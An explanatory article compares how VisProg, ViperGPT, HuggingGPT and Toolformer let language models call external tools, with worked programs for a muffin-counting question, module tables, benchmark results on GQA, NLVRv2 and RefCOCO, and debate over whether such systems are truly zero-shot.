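# How language models call external tools: VisProg, HuggingGPT, ViperGPT and Toolformer compared

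## What it means for a language model to call a tool

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it predicts which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds it and repeats the process. It cannot open a web page, run a calculator or read a clock on its own, but it can call a tool by writing text in an agreed form, such as the word "calculator" followed by a sum. Ordinary software recognises that text, does the sum and inserts the answer into the passage, and the model continues from there.

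*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a tool as any program that runs outside the model and that the model uses by writing a function call with the program's inputs. The program can be a few lines of arithmetic or another neural network, such as an object detector, which locates a given object in a picture.

Four systems from November 2022 to March 2023 call tools in different ways. *Visual Programming*, by Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), presented VisProg, in which a language model writes a short program and each line runs a vision model or some other routine. In *Toolformer*, published in February 2023, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a model to insert calls into its own sentences. *ViperGPT*, published in March by Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) of Columbia University, has a language model write ordinary Python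 code that calls vision models. *HuggingGPT*, published the same month by Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia, has ChatGPT split a request into subtasks and assign each one to a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models.

### One call from start to finish

*TALM* (Tool Augmented Language Models), a Google paper by Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), gives a short example.

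1. A user asks how hot it will get in New York today.
2. The model writes the name of a weather tool and the input "region=NYC", then a marker: a vertical bar and the word "result".
3. The marker causes the surrounding software to run the weather lookup.
4. The software appends what comes back to the text: a precipitation chance of 10, a high of 20°C, a low of 12°C.
5. The model continues from the longer text and writes that today's high will be 20°C.

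The model takes no part in steps 3 and 4. When it resumes, the forecast is more text to continue from. The interruption matters because a model that kept generating past the marker would make up a forecast, which can look just like a real one.

The harness is the software that offers the tools, runs the calls and returns the results. It also has to handle text that is not a valid call. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, a fixed list of commands for a web browser. The harness ignored anything else the model wrote while browsing, but still counted it against the limit on actions.

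The model and the harness need a shared description of the tools the model can call: their names, the inputs (or arguments) each one takes, and what each one returns. This description is the API (application programming interface). For the weather tool, it would list one name, one argument and a line of text as the output. Systems can write the calls themselves in different formats. TALM used plain text, while many later systems use JSON, a notation that stores data in labelled fields. In JSON, the same call might be `{"tool": "weather", "region": "NYC"}`. This format marks where the argument begins and ends, so a program can extract it unambiguously. When a task needs several calls, the calls and the links between them form a plan, and the language model that writes the plan is the controller.

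Calling tools is now a built-in ability of the leading models. In Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, for example, developers describe each tool with a schema for its inputs, and Claude returns a structured request for their code to carry out. Anthropic explains that Claude cannot run that code itself, so each of these calls is still a round trip, as in the weather example.

### Examples in the prompt, or further training

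An easy way to teach a model the agreed form is to put solved examples, called in-context examples, into the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts writing. Gupta and Kembhavi illustrate this with translation. If GPT-3 is given "good morning" paired with "bonjour", "good day" paired with "bonne journée", and then "good evening" with nothing beside it, it fills in "bonsoir". The same method works when the second item in each pair is a tool call. In-context examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that are set during training.

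The other way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on texts that contain calls. This changes the model's weights so that it can make calls without examples in its prompt. However, someone has to supply the training texts, and a new tool may require new ones.

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, divide the field this way, placing HuggingGPT and ViperGPT under prompting and Toolformer under training. They say prompting is flexible and quick to set up, but slow and expensive to run, and tends to break on long tasks. Training, they say, moves the expense to the start, because it requires building a large, clean dataset. They describe a general shift from prompting to training in 2023 and 2024, and a further shift since then to learning from trial and error.

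### What the models of 2022 lacked

Arithmetic was the most embarrassing weakness. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested the model on 2,000 random problems of each type, with solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation, not just recalling a memorised table.

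GPT-3 also did badly on math word problems. Schick and colleagues tested it on three sets of them zero-shot, which here means with instructions but no solved examples, and it scored between 10% and 20%. They used the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of that failure may have little to do with arithmetic. *PAL* (2022) found that models often broke a problem into the right steps but then made mistakes in working them out. It therefore had the model write the steps as a Python program and used Python to compute the answer.

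Newer models no longer have this weakness on short sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (weights), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, scored from 98.5% to 100% on simple addition and subtraction with no special training in arithmetic.

A language model cannot learn today's date from its training data, because that text was written earlier. Schick and colleagues wrote a set of questions that depend on the current date, such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago, and GPT-3 got 0.8% of them right. *LaMDA* (2022), on Google's dialogue model of that name, makes the same point with the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal. A larger model may memorise more facts, but his age changes every year. Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that help a model with something it can already partly do from tools that add something it cannot do at all. A calendar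 is in the second group, while a calculator was in the first in 2022 and has since lost much of its value for small sums.

HuggingGPT, published in March 2023, described the language models of the day as confined to text and unable to process vision or speech. It also cited exceptions, the vision-language models Flamingo and BLIP-2, which took images and text together and answered in text. But GPT-3, which VisProg used as its controller, could not process images, and ViperGPT called BLIP-2 as a tool to answer simple questions about parts of a picture.

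### Where the idea came from

VisProg and ViperGPT descend from a line of vision research that did not use large language models. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015; conference version 2016), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues observed that "where is the dog?" shares parts with both "what color is the dog?" and "where is the cat?". Their system assembled a separate neural network for each question from reusable modules. A grammar parser reduced "what color is the truck" to color(truck), and fixed rules turned that into a layout of modules. One module produced a heat map of the truck's location, and a second used the picture and the heat map to name a colour. The training questions for one dataset of ordinary photographs produced 66,549 different layouts.

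The gains were mainly on hard questions. Many questions in the existing datasets needed little composition, so the group built a set of puzzles about abstract shapes, on which its system beat competing systems by up to 25 percentage points.

The modules were trained together using only pictures, questions and answers. Nobody had to label the correct output of the truck-finding module, but the joint training was also the approach's weakness. According to Surís and colleagues, the early systems depended on hand-tuned parsers. Later ones learned the layout by reinforcement learning (trying layouts and rewarding those that led to right answers), which was hard to get working from scratch. Training the modules at the same time made this harder, and the modules often didn't learn the jobs their designers intended. VisProg and ViperGPT still create a new program for every question, but they drop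 the joint training. A language model writes the program, and the modules (tools that a program can call by name) are mostly models that other people had already trained for other purposes.

A second line of work connected models to tools through text. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people using a text browser to answer questions, and the model learned to search, follow links and quote passages. LaMDA had a calculator, a translator and a search system. Output beginning with "TS", for toolset, went to the tools, and output beginning with "User" went to the person. The software tried each query on all three tools, and any tool that could not parse it returned nothing, so the model did not have to choose one. Training LaMDA to do this took 40,000 hand-annotated dialogue turns.

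TALM, in May 2022, reduced that labour. Parisi and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, on a small set of example tool calls, only 150 for a test of general-knowledge questions. They then had the model attempt many more questions for which they had the right answers but no example calls. When a call led to the right answer, they added the whole sequence to the training set, then fine-tuned the model again and repeated the process. With search, a model of 220 million parameters beat one of 3 billion without it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because the index held only the Wikipedia passages supplied with the dataset's questions, far less text than the web. A more serious limit was that each fine-tuned model handled one kind of task with a tool chosen in advance, a restriction that Toolformer set out to remove.

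### The four systems side by side

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) says the early research addressed a simple question, whether a model can select a suitable tool and write a valid call. But three of the four systems compared here already linked several calls together.

| System | Who writes the plan | Form of the plan | Tools | Do weights change? | Does a result reach the model before its next call? |
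|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg (November 2022) | GPT-3 | A program with one module call per line | 20 modules: vision models, a language model, image editing, arithmetic and logic | No | No, GPT-3 writes the whole program first |
| Toolformer (February 2023) | The fine-tuned model itself, GPT-J | No separate plan, only calls inside running text | Question answering, Wikipedia search, calculator, calendar, translation | Yes | The result arrives mid-sentence, but the tests allowed one call per input |
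| ViperGPT (March 2023) | Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code | A Python function | Vision models, GPT-3 and Python's own functions | No | No, Codex writes the whole function first |
| HuggingGPT (March 2023) | ChatGPT | A JSON list of subtasks and their dependencies | Models on Hugging Face | No | No, ChatGPT lists all the subtasks first and reads the results when it writes the answer |

The last column needs careful reading. A ViperGPT program can contain an "if" statement, so what it does may depend on what a vision model finds. However, Codex has to write both branches before the vision model's result determines which one runs.

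### The muffin question

ViperGPT opens with a small problem that makes the differences between the four systems easy to see. Given a picture of eight muffins and two children, how many muffins should each child get for a fair split?

The answer is four. Reaching it requires finding and counting the muffins and children in the picture, knowing that "fair" means an even split, which the picture does not show, and dividing. An end-to-end model, a single network that goes from picture and question straight to an answer, has to do all of this internally. If it answers "three", nobody can tell whether it missed two muffins or divided badly. Surís and colleagues also doubt that such a network would keep getting the answer right as the numbers of muffins and children changed.

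A system that calls tools can use an object detector to find the muffins and children in the picture, and a calculator or Python to do the division, leaving the language model to work out what "fair" requires. Users can then check the intermediate counts. VisProg, ViperGPT and HuggingGPT can take the picture as input, but Toolformer's tools all work on text, so someone would have to tell it that there are eight muffins and two children before it could call its calculator.

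## How VisProg writes a program from worked examples

GPT-3 needs worked examples in its prompt to write VisProg programs. In the slides for their conference talk, Gupta and Kembhavi give it the instruction "Replace the BMW with an Audi and cloudy sky with a clear sky", followed by "Program:", and GPT-3 continues with a sentence about an Audi driving under a clear sky. When three worked examples precede the same instruction, it writes a program that finds and replaces the car, then finds and replaces the sky.

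Each example pairs an English instruction with a program that a person wrote by hand. The prompt ends with the new instruction and "Program:", so the most likely continuation is another program in the same style. GPT-3 never receives the picture. The published prompts also don't include a list of modules, so the examples have to show which modules exist and how to call them. The modules and variables therefore have descriptive names, such as Replace, CropRight and IMAGE0, so that GPT-3 can infer what each one is for.

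### How a program runs

One of the hand-written examples answers the question "What color is the curtain that is to the right of the mirror?"

```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='mirror')
IMAGE0=CropRight(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What color is the curtain?')
RESULT=ANSWER0
```

In the first line, `BOX0` is the output variable, where VisProg will store the result. `Loc` is the module, an object detector. The named arguments in brackets are `image`, the picture to search, and `object`, the thing to look for. The quotation marks show that 'mirror' is plain text, whereas `IMAGE`, without them, is a variable that already has a value.

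The second line uses `BOX0` to crop the picture to the area to the right of the mirror. The third passes that area to `Vqa`, a vision-language model, with a question. This question is shorter than the user's because, after the cropping, it doesn't need to mention the mirror.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps a dictionary, a table that links each variable name to its current value. At first, the dictionary holds only the input picture. For each line of the program in turn, the interpreter calls the module named there and adds the output to the dictionary. A value can be a list of boxes, a cropped picture, a number or a piece of text.

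Every module has three methods, which are functions that the interpreter can call. The Count module in the code that Gupta and Kembhavi released is a simple case:

1. `parse` reads the line and extracts the name of the variable that holds the boxes and the name of the output variable.
2. `execute` looks up the boxes in the dictionary, counts them and stores the number.
3. `html` produces a fragment of a web page that displays the boxes and the count.

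To add a module, a developer writes these three methods, registers the module with the interpreter, and gives GPT-3 an example that uses it.

VisProg deliberately limits its programs to one call per line, and the interpreter runs every line in order, without loops. A program can express a condition only inside `Eval`, which evaluates a short Python expression such as `'yes' if 2 > 0 else 'no'`. ViperGPT removed these restrictions by using full Python.

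### The 20 modules

| Job | Modules | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, faces or regions | Loc, FaceDet, Seg | Three vision models: OWL-ViT, DSFD and MaskFormer |
| Matching regions to words | Select, Classify | CLIP, which scores how well a text fits a picture |
| Answering a question about a picture | Vqa | ViLT, a vision-language model |
| Recalling facts | List | GPT-3 |
| Painting in new content | Replace | Stable Diffusion, an image generator |
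| Cropping, labelling and decorating pictures | Crop, CropLeft, CropRight, CropAbove, CropBelow, Tag, Emoji, ColorPop, BgBlur | Image-processing code |
| Counting, calculating and returning the answer | Count, Eval, Result | Python |

VisProg uses GPT-3 both as the controller that writes the program and as the tool that List calls. For example, when a program needs the names of a television show's main characters, List sends GPT-3 a separate prompt and gets back the names, separated by commas.

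Some modules behave in ways a reader of the program would not guess. Select picks the region with the highest CLIP score, however poor the match. In one failed edit, it picked a mountain when the instruction was about the ocean. If Loc finds several objects, Crop keeps only the highest-ranked one. Gupta and Kembhavi show a program for "Is there a helmet in the photo that is not blue?" that crops to the top-ranked helmet and checks its colour. In a photo with several helmets, it could easily miss a red one.

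VisProg's programs do not depend on which model a module uses. The released code replaces ViLT with BLIP, a stronger model, without changing the program format.

### The muffin question as a program

A VisProg program for the muffin question could look like this. It is a constructed illustration of the format, not output from GPT-3.

```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='muffin')
ANSWER0=Count(bbox=BOX0)
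BOX1=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='child')
ANSWER1=Count(bbox=BOX1)
ANSWER2=Eval("{ANSWER0} // {ANSWER1}")
RESULT=ANSWER2
```

If the detector works, `BOX0` holds eight boxes and `BOX1` holds two, so `ANSWER0` is 8 and `ANSWER1` is 2. `Eval` replaces the names in curly brackets with these values, then calculates `8 // 2`. The double slash is Python's division without a remainder, and the result is 4.

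If the detector misses a muffin, the expression becomes `7 // 2`, and the program returns 3 without reporting an error. If the detector finds no children, the program stops because it cannot divide by zero. VisProg could not recover from that error. A later description of the project, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists stopping after an execution error among the limitations that VisProg's developers removed in a successor, CodeNav.

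### The visual rationale

As the program runs, the interpreter joins the fragments from the `html` methods into one page, which Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. The page shows each line of the program with its inputs and output. For the muffin question, a user would see the picture with a box around each muffin, then the number 8, then the children and the number 2, and finally the division, so a missed muffin would be easy to spot.

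This record is more reliable than an explanation that a language model writes after answering, because it consists of the actual values that produced the answer. But it does not show how each module computed its output. For the question "Is there a green stop sign or traffic light?", the rationale contains two boxes labelled as green stop signs in a picture that has none. A user can see which step went wrong, but not why the detector drew the boxes.

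A program can also reach the right answer through doubtful steps. One of the successful examples checks whether the right picture has more birds than the left. ViLT gave 100 for the left and 6 for the right, so the program returned "False". That answer would still be correct if either count were far off, but an error that large would make the answer to the muffin question wrong.

### Questions about one picture: GQA

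Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on four tasks. The first used GQA, a collection of multi-step questions about photographs. Hudson and Manning (2019) built *GQA* from scene graphs, annotations that list the objects in a photograph, their properties and how they relate to each other. Their software turned these into 22 million questions, each with the chain of operations needed to answer it. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the operations are to select the table, check that it is white, find the apple on it and identify the apple's colour.

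Many questions about pictures can be guessed without looking at the picture. If a question asks what color a tomato is, for example, "red" is usually right. To make guessing less useful, Hudson and Manning reduced the collection to 1.7 million questions with a more even spread of answers. A model that received only the text of the questions still got 42.1% right. Strong vision models of the time got 54.1%, and people got 89.3%.

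GQA suits VisProg well because its questions were generated from chains of simple operations. To limit GPT-3 costs, Gupta and Kembhavi used a sample with up to 20 questions from each of about 100 question types, or roughly 2,000 at most. The sample gives rare types as much weight as common ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on the full test.

The baseline was ViLT, the model inside VisProg's Vqa module, given each complete question. ViLT was trained on a different set of questions about single images. The table also includes results for the second task, NLVRv2.

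| System | GQA sample | NLVRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ViLT alone, not trained on GQA | 47.8% | n/a |
| ViLT fine-tuned on NLVRv2 | n/a | 76.3% |
| VisProg, one prompt of randomly drawn examples (24 for GQA, 16 for NLVRv2) | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| VisProg, one hand-picked prompt (20 and 12 examples) | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| VisProg, voting over five runs (24 and 16 examples per run) | 50.5% | 62.4% |

The best version of VisProg beat ViLT by 2.7 points, or about 50 questions. The single random prompt, though chosen as the best of five on a separate validation set, beat ViLT by only 0.4 points, or about eight questions. Writing programs therefore helped very little until Gupta and Kembhavi improved the choice of examples or combined several runs. VisProg also had an object detector that ViLT lacked, so the test does not separate the benefit of breaking up the question from that of the extra model.

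For voting, Gupta and Kembhavi ran VisProg five times on each question, each time with a different random selection from their 31 hand-written examples, and took the most common answer. A different selection can lead GPT-3 to write a different program, so the correct answer can still win if one program is wrong. They attribute the gain from voting to the larger number of examples that contribute to each answer. They did not use comparable voting for ViLT.

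The hand-picked prompt did almost as well with a fifth of the computation. It contained 16 of the 31 examples and four new ones written to cover mistakes seen on the validation set. Accuracy on the validation questions generally rose with more examples in the prompt. It levelled off sooner on NLVRv2, probably because those programs use fewer modules, so GPT-3 needs fewer demonstrations.

### Statements about two pictures: NLVRv2

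*A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) introduced NLVRv2, also written NLVR2, a dataset of about 107,000 items. Each item has two photographs and a sentence written by a person, and the task is to decide whether the sentence is true of the pair. Every sentence appears with some pairs that make it true and others that make it false, which makes the answer hard to guess from the words alone, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for vision-language models.

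The version of ViLT that VisProg used takes only one picture at a time, so VisProg runs it on each picture separately and combines the answers with Eval. One program checks the claim that two pictures contain six people and two boats in total by using ViLT to count the people and boats in each. ViLT counted four people in one picture and three in the other, and one boat in each. Since 4 + 3 is not 6, the program returned "False".

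VisProg scored 62.4% on the full public test set, against 76.3% for a version of ViLT fine-tuned on NLVRv2. Guessing would score 50%, so VisProg's margin over chance was less than half that of the fine-tuned model. But VisProg did this two-picture task using a model that had never been trained on pairs of pictures.

With newer component models, VisProg has since passed the fine-tuned score that Gupta and Kembhavi describe as an upper bound. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran VisProg with its original style of prompt and a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the controller. It scored 73.6% with BLIP answering the questions about pictures and 78.2% with InternVL1.5, a later vision-language model. Neither BLIP nor InternVL1.5 was trained on NLVRv2 for these runs.

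### Naming and editing what is in a picture

No standard test existed for the other two tasks, so Gupta and Kembhavi made their own. In knowledge tagging, VisProg has to label people or objects whose names are not in the instruction. For "Tag the 7 main characters on the TV show Big Bang Theory", it writes a program that finds the faces, gets a list of characters from GPT-3, matches faces to names with CLIP and draws the labels.

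VisProg can work with a flawed list. For a photograph of Narendra Modi and Justin Trudeau, Gupta and Kembhavi asked for the prime ministers of North American and Asian countries. GPT-3's list included two prime ministers of New Zealand and named Cambodia's Hun Sen twice. VisProg still labelled both men correctly, because their names were on the list and CLIP matched them to the right faces.

The tagging test had 100 instructions for 46 pictures, with 253 objects to label. A label counted as correct if the name was right and the area its box shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. VisProg's precision, the share of its labels that were correct, was 69.0%. Its recall, the share of the objects that it labelled correctly, was 59.1%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 63.7%. F1 was 80.6% for finding the objects without naming them, so much of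 the difficulty was in the names.

The editing test used 65 pictures and 107 instructions to hide faces behind emoji, highlight objects, or replace one thing with another. Gupta and Kembhavi judged the results themselves and accepted 64 of the 107 edits (59.8%). When VisProg replaced an object, they ignored visual flaws as long as the new picture had the right content. They did not run a competing system on either task, so these scores don't show whether another approach would have done better.

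Rewording the instructions with the help of the visual rationales raised tagging F1 from 63.7% to 75.7% and the share of successful edits from 59.8% to 66.4%, or seven more edits. For example, if a rationale showed that Loc had found nothing useful for "item", the new instruction could use "kitchen appliance" instead. Changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM" gave List a more precise question. For edits, naming the object's category restricted Select to regions of that category.

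These gains come from the same pictures on which the first attempts had failed. They are a fair measure of what a patient user can achieve by looking at a result and trying again, but not of how VisProg would do on new instructions. Gupta and Kembhavi use "instruction tuning" to mean changing only the user's words, though the term now usually refers to a kind of fine-tuning.

### What "without training" leaves out

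The full title of the VisProg paper includes the phrase "visual reasoning without training". Gupta and Kembhavi define training as learning that adjusts a model's weights, and by that definition the claim is true because they fine-tuned neither GPT-3 nor any of the modules.

VisProg needed 31 hand-written example programs for GQA, 16 for NLVRv2, 14 for tagging and 10 for editing. In *Insights into Top Paper Nominee, "Visual Programming"* (2023), an interview published by CVPR, the computer vision conference where VisProg won a best paper award, VisProg's developers say that fewer than 20 examples can replace tens of thousands or even millions of training samples. That fits every task except GQA, whose prompts in the results above held 20 to 24 examples each.

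Gupta and Kembhavi say that the examples are easy to write because a person only has to list the steps to the answer. For tagging and editing, they invented the instructions without needing any pictures. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024) disagree in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*. They argue that good examples require skilled programmers who know how language models behave, and that the examples fit one dataset, language model and API, so someone has to rewrite them if any of these changes. They conclude that systems such as VisProg and ViperGPT "should not be called zero-shot".

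The disagreement is partly about what "zero-shot" means. Gupta and Kembhavi call their NLVRv2 result zero-shot because no module was trained on image pairs, but the statements in their examples came from the NLVRv2 training set. Under a stricter definition that allows no solved examples, the result is not zero-shot.

Gupta and Kembhavi's own practice supports part of the criticism. They wrote four of the GQA examples in response to errors on the validation set, and the instructions for the released code recommend that users who get a wrong program write a correct one and add it to the prompt. As in training, mistakes lead to corrections, but a person writes the corrections and the prompt stores them. This takes very little data, but the system handles only what the examples cover. Gupta and Kembhavi report that VisProg failed on a question about which piece of furniture is made of the same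 material as a shelf. The program should have identified the material first and then used that answer in its next question. None of the GQA examples did this, and GPT-3 did not produce such a step without an example.

A language model can write some of the worked examples. Stanic and colleagues started with 16 questions that had known answers but no programs. They had a language model write programs for these questions without examples, kept the programs that gave the best answers, and used those as the examples for new questions. They tested this on their own version of ViperGPT, not on VisProg. Accuracy on GQA rose only from 30.0% to 30.6%. The method helped more when the task was to draw a box around a described object, where the average overlap with the correct box rose from 42.3% to 47.3%.

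A drawback of leaving the modules untrained is that VisProg normally cannot learn from a wrong final answer, because each module passes on only its top choice. Wan and colleagues describe a question about whether a picture had a laptop or a chair made of plastic. For the laptop, the vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30. VisProg passed on "no" and discarded the probabilities.

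Wan and colleagues kept the probabilities and carried them through the program. For an "or", they multiplied the probabilities that each part is false and subtracted the result from 1. The final answer's probability then depends smoothly on the weights of the vision models, so ordinary training methods can adjust those weights using only the correct final answers, without labels for the individual steps. After training, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the laptop. With BLIP as the question-answering module, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVRv2.

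In their GQA results, the 2.7-point gain of 2022 did not recur with InternVL1.5. The model answered 63.2% of the questions correctly when it received them directly, but only 56.3% as the question-answering module inside an untrained VisProg.

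## How ViperGPT writes Python against a list of functions

VisProg's programs are in a format that Gupta and Kembhavi invented, so GPT-3 has to learn it from the prompt. ViperGPT's programs are in Python, and Codex was trained on a great deal of Python from the internet. Surís and colleagues therefore give Codex a list of functions and have it write code that calls them.

### From a question to a program to a result

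Surís and colleagues describe the system with two equations:

z = π(q)

r = φ(x, z)

Here q is the question and x is the picture or video. The program generator, π, turns the question into a program, z. The execution engine, φ, runs z on x and produces the result, r, which can be text, a choice from a list or a region of the picture.

The picture appears only in the second equation. Codex, which serves as π, writes the program from the question alone, so it would write the same muffin program for a picture with no muffins as for one with eight. Users can add facts about the picture as a comment in the code. In one example, the request is for the car in the correct lane, and the program looks for a car in the right half of the picture if the comment places the photo in the US, or in the left half if it places the photo in the UK.

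Earlier systems with this two-part design typically had to train both parts. ViperGPT uses Codex, without further training, as the program generator π. Its execution engine φ combines the standard Python interpreter, which handles logic, with existing vision models, which handle perception.

### What Codex receives

The prompt consists of the API followed by the question. The API lists each function's name and the types of its inputs and output. Most functions also have a description in plain English and a short example. For instance, `find` is described as taking the name of an object and returning a list of matching crops, or an empty list if there are none. Its example is a four-line program that returns the children in a picture.

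Surís and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the code that runs the vision models out of the prompt. The full code would not have fitted within the amount of text that language models could take in at once. Leaving it out also lets a developer replace one object detector with another without changing what Codex receives. The published API does contain some function bodies of a line or two, but most of these only pass the call on to a model.

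The examples also contain advice on how to split up a question. A comment in one recommends sending questions about relations, such as what is in front of a horse, to the vision-language model without splitting them. Several others handle failed detections. If the detector finds no cap, for example, the program sends the whole question about the cap to the vision-language model.

Surís and colleagues adapted the prompt to each benchmark by removing unneeded functions and adding examples that resembled the benchmark's questions. So when they call the results zero-shot, they mean that they never trained on images from the task. They also say that ViperGPT can work without in-context examples, but Stanic and colleagues point out that the prompt contains several examples written for a specific dataset.

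### The functions and the models behind them

Most of the functions belong to a Python class (a template for objects that bundle data with functions) called `ImagePatch`. Each `ImagePatch` object holds a picture or a rectangular crop of one, along with the crop's position in the original.

| Function | What it returns | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | A list of crops, one for each matching object | GLIP, an object detector |
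| `exists` | True or False: is the object there? | GLIP |
| `verify_property` | True or False: does the object have this property? | X-VLM, which scores how well a text fits a picture |
| `best_text_match`, `best_image_match` | The phrase that best fits a crop, or the crop that best fits a phrase | X-VLM |
| `simple_query` | A short answer to a question about the crop | BLIP-2, a vision-language model |
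| `compute_depth` | The typical (median) relative depth of the crop | MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single picture |
| `llm_query` | An answer to a question in text | GPT-3 |

Since `find` returns new `ImagePatch` objects, a program can call the other functions on each crop. For example, it can find a car and then query BLIP-2 about the car's brand using only that crop. It can also compare the positions of two crops with arithmetic, without calling a model.

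`exists` calls `find` and checks whether the returned list is empty, so any mistake GLIP makes affects both functions. `verify_property` tests only the property and does not check that the object is there.

`llm_query` does not receive the picture, so a program has to pass it any information from the picture as text. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what colour results from combining the colours of a viper and a flower. BLIP-2 returns "blue" for the viper and "red" for the flower. The program inserts both words into a question for GPT-3, which returns "purple".

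A second class, `VideoSegment`, represents a video or part of one as a numbered series of frames. A program can go through the frames one at a time, each as an `ImagePatch`, or cut out a shorter segment. The `select_answer` function gives GPT-3 the text the program has collected, the question and a list of possible answers, and GPT-3 picks one. None of the models the program calls was built for video, so the program has to infer events from still frames and their order.

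### The muffin program

The program that Surís and colleagues print for the muffin question has five lines:

1. `def execute_command(image):` defines a function that takes the picture as its input. ViperGPT runs the program by calling this function.
2. `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` turns the picture into an `ImagePatch`, so that the other functions become available.
3. `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")` runs GLIP on the picture with the word "muffin". GLIP finds eight, so `muffin_patches` is a list of eight crops.
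4. `kid_patches = image_patch.find("kid")` does the same for the children and produces a list of two crops.
5. `return str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))` works out the answer. `len` counts the items in each list, which gives 8 and 2. Python calculates `8 // 2`, `str` turns the result into text, and the program returns "4".

Codex translated "fair" into division when it wrote the code, before any vision model had processed the picture. GLIP then detected the objects, and Python did the division.

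The constructed VisProg program for the same question had six lines because counting and dividing each needed a separate module call. The two programs otherwise do the same thing, and Python is mainly a convenience for this question.

### What full Python adds

Python matters more when the number of steps depends on what is in the picture. VisProg's program for "Is there a helmet in the photo that is not blue?" checked only the top-ranked helmet, but a program in ViperGPT's format can check every helmet. The following example was made up for illustration and is not output from Codex.

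```
def execute_command(image):
    image_patch = ImagePatch(image)
    for helmet_patch in image_patch.find("helmet"):
        if not helmet_patch.verify_property("helmet", "blue"):
            return "yes"
    return "no"
```

The `for` loop goes through the helmets one by one. The `if` condition tests each helmet's colour, and the program returns "yes" as soon as it finds one that is not blue. If it finds none, it returns "no".

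The program handles the question's "not" with Python's `not`, so X-VLM only has to judge whether a helmet is blue. On their project page, Surís and colleagues write, "Negation is programmatic, not neural." This helps because, as *Self Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis* (2024) points out, a vision-language model may answer "is the car blue?" correctly and still fail on "is the car not blue?".

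A loop can also call several models for each object. For the request "Drink with zero alcohol", one of the published programs finds the drinks in a picture, uses BLIP-2 to identify each one and then uses GPT-3 to check whether it contains alcohol. GPT-3 outputs "yes" for gin, Tullamore Dew and Bacardi and "no" for Dr Pepper, so the program returns the crop with the Dr Pepper. With ten bottles in the picture, the same program could make up to 20 calls to the two models.

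The programs interpret words such as "front" and "left" by sorting objects. For "pizza front", the program sorts the pizzas by depth and returns the first. To find the car on the left, it sorts the cars by horizontal position.

One example program uses these pieces together to find the two kids who are furthest from a woman right before she hugs a girl in a video. The program goes through the frames until BLIP-2 detects a hug, then steps back one frame. It sorts the kids in that frame by their distance from the woman and returns the last two.

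This freedom creates a security risk. In the notes with the released code, Surís and colleagues warn that they do not control what the language model writes and that running it can be dangerous. They recommend a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and their code for running whole datasets executes generated programs only if the user turns that setting on. They consider malicious code unlikely because the prompts include no functions for handling files. But Python has its own file functions, which a program can use even if the prompt does not list them.

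### Results on four tasks

Surís and colleagues tested ViperGPT on finding a described object (RefCOCO and RefCOCO+), multi-step questions about photographs (GQA), questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) and multiple-choice questions about videos (NExT-QA). The scores below are percentages. The last column shows the best score among the listed systems trained for the task.

| Benchmark | ViperGPT | Zero-shot baselines | Best with training |
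|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 72.0 | GLIP 55.0, ReCLIP 58.6 | OFA 94.0 |
| RefCOCO+ | 67.0 | GLIP 52.2, ReCLIP 60.5 | OFA 91.7 |
| GQA | 48.1 | BLIP-2 44.7 | CRF 72.1 |
| OK-VQA | 51.9 | BLIP-2 45.9, Flamingo 50.6 | PromptCap 58.8 |
| NExT-QA, all questions | 60.0 | None | HiTeA 63.1 |
| NExT-QA, hard questions about time | 49.8 | None | HiTeA 48.6 |
| NExT-QA, hard questions about causes | 56.4 | None | HiTeA 47.8 |

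The largest gain is on RefCOCO, where ViperGPT beats GLIP, its own object detector, by 17 points. Descriptions in RefCOCO+, unlike those in RefCOCO, cannot mention where an object is. ViperGPT still beats GLIP there by 14.8 points, although its lead over ReCLIP shrinks from 13.4 points to 6.5. ViperGPT therefore seems to gain from more than comparing objects' positions, and one likely source is X-VLM, which can choose among the objects that GLIP finds.

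ViperGPT beats BLIP-2 by 3.4 points on GQA. VisProg's gain over ViLT was similar, at 2.7 points, but on a different selection of GQA questions. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain comes from the program and how much from the extra models, which later researchers tested directly.

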